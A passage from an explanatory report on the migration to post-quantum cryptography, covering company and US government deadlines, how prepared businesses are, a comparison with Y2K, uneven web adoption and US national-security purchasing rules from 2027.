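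| The same | The whole federal migration | 2035 | The same |
| Google Cloud, August 2026 | Protection against recording | End of 2027 | A step towards Google's 2029 target |
| The same | Signatures and key management | End of 2028 | The same |
| Cloudflare, December 2026 | Cloudflare's own systems | End of 2027 | AI-accelerated research |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, December 2026 | The two companies' own systems | First half of 2027 | AI discoveries they have not published |

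Mascellino reports that Microsoft had also adopted a 2029 deadline by August. The companies' deadlines are earlier than most of the government's, partly because a company can choose to cover only systems it controls, while the federal government has to include old equipment in thousands of offices. The government's deadline for finishing all the work is still 2035.

The discoveries behind the December rush came from a different line of research, so the rush doesn't prove that the people who were alarmed in March were right. An organisation that followed Westerbaan's advice in April is still better placed now, because the replacement for RSA and elliptic curves is the same whichever attack comes first.

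### How ready organisations are

Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *How seriously is your business taking the 'Q-Day' threat*, reported in September that many businesses still had not prepared, and that some experts had begun to talk about limiting the damage. Businesses short of money had spent their security budgets on more immediate threats. That was often reasonable when the usual estimate for Q-Day was 2035 or later, but starting later does not shorten the work.

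Afifi-Sabet compares the task with Y2K, on which the world spent about $300 billion. Everybody knew the Y2K deadline, so managers could plan backwards from 1 January 2000. Managers planning for Q-Day have to justify the expense without a date, and may never be able to show that it was necessary.

The best measurements cover only the web, where progress has been uneven. Most visits to Cloudflare's network now use post-quantum key exchange because of browser updates, but most of the customers' servers behind the network still lack it. Thousands of businesses are responsible for changing those servers, and many may not know they need to.

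Segal expects small firms to benefit when their cloud providers upgrade, just as many became safer when they moved their computing to large companies, but he expects those that keep critical data on their own networks to struggle. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which sells certificate-management tools, told Otto that critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money or staff would struggle most. Hickman's company profits from the migration, but his view is consistent with Segal's and with Goldberg's remarks about cars, satellites and utilities.

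From 1 January 2027, anything new that the US buys for its national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods. The NSA warned in December that equipment bought without them could stay vulnerable for its whole working life and would be expensive to replace early. Buyers can find some suitable products. Executive Gov describes a CISA list of product types that use post-quantum cryptography, which begins with cloud services, web software, networking equipment and software that protects individual computers.
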